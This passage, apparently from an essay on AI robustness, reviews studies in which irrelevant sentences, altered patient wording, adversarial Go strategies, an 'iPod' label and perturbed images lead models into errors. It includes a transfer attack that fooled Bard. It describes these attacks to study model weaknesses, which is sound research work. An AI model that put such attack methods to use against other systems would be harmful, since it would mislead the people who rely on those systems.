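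These mistakes are partly understandable. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a rule that uses all the numbers works well in training. A pupil might also wonder whether the small kiwis were meant to count. Neither explanation applies to a 2025 study that added a sentence about cats sleeping for most of their lives to mathematics problems. The addition more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer in some reasoning models, although they made few errors to begin with and still got most answers right.

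In medicine, the irrelevant input can be the way a patient writes. In a 2025 study, MIT researchers added typing errors, extra spaces, exclamation marks, or hesitant or dramatic wording to patients' messages, without changing the medical facts. Four language models then advised patients to manage their problem at home 7% to 9% more often. Dramatic wording had the largest effect. As with the asthma rule, someone who needs care may not get it.

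*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) makes similar changes to cases from several sources, including a medical forum, licensing exam questions and messages from cancer patients. In one case, a 58-year-old woman on chemotherapy writes that she feels very lightheaded. Clinicians judged the cases too, and their decisions also depended on more than the medical facts. The models were more sensitive to a patient's gender and style of writing, while the clinicians were more sensitive to whether they read the original text or an AI-written summary.

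Training on web text probably helps with the simplest of these changes. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) says this training taught models how people describe illness in everyday language, and that they handle typing errors better than earlier software did. But writing style can also be a spurious feature, if dramatic messages in the training data tended to come from people who weren't very ill.

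Indirect evidence suggests that newer models are much harder to distract. Claude Fable scored 81.9% on SimpleBench, whose trick questions often include irrelevant details. That is close to the human volunteers' average. In *Humanity's First Exam*, few of the errors came from the text questions. Asking a new model about Oliver's kiwis would prove little, because the problem is so widely discussed online that the model has probably seen the answer. A proper retest would need new problems, each asked with and without the extra sentence.

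### Superhuman at Go, and beatable by an amateur

Training data for the board game Go are harder to fault than photographs or patients' messages. The rules are fixed, the winner is always clear, and a program can produce unlimited data by playing against itself. KataGo learned mainly from such games and plays far better than any human.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained only to beat the Go program KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by completely surrounding it. The opponent lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe, until it can no longer save the ring. A moderately good human player would see the danger many moves earlier.

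The opponent won by using a particular strategy rather than by being good at Go. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and used it without a computer to beat several superhuman programs convincingly, so the weakness wasn't peculiar to KataGo. More calculation didn't remove the weakness, since the trained opponent could still win when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before every move.

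KataGo's developers tried to defend it with adversarial training, adding positions from the attack to its training games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the attacker, after further training, won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. In February 2024 the developers added positions from the new attacks. Another attacker, which used a larger and more oblong ring, then won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, although KataGo was examining 65,536 positions per move.

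The researchers also tried two defences of their own. One alternated many times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, and the other replaced KataGo's network with one of a different design. The defences stopped the attacks they had been trained on, but newly trained attackers still beat both in about four games out of five, compared with nearly every game for the original attack. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings and not the general principle that a surrounded ring dies.

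Self-play explains how a system can be so skilled and yet so unreliable in the worst case. KataGo trained against copies of itself, and nothing in that training led them to build such rings. Its rating measures how it does against opponents who try to play well, and those games contain almost no examples of its weakness. A human champion might also have blind spots that an opponent could find by playing millions of games against a frozen copy of the champion. But a champion who lost to the ring once or twice would look out for it in the next game, whereas KataGo will keep losing the same way until someone retrains it.

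### Which failures shrank

Failures on unusual objects and scenes shrank the most. CLIP's 40-point lead on ObjectNet over a network with the same ImageNet accuracy is strong evidence of this, and the experiments that removed training pictures give some idea of the cause. The models of 2026 are harder to judge because companies rarely publish their training data. When a new model recognises an upside-down bus, outsiders can't tell whether it has generalised or was trained on many pictures of them.

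The results for spurious features are mixed. Larger networks rely more on shape and less on texture, and CLIP depends less on the habits of ImageNet's photographers. But training on web data also introduced new shortcuts, such as assuming that an animal has the usual number of legs, or relying on writing in the image. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. There is good evidence that such shortcuts persist in models up to the middle of 2026, but little for the strongest models since.

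Larger models and more data have helped least with adversarial noise. Accuracy on adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images has levelled off at about 74%, even with 300 million extra training images. In 2023, researchers in China altered photographs to fool openly available image networks, then showed them to Google's Bard, whose weights they couldn't see. Bard described 22% of them wrongly. That model is long obsolete, and an attack on one of its successors might succeed more or less often, but training larger models on more data doesn't directly require them to withstand such changes.
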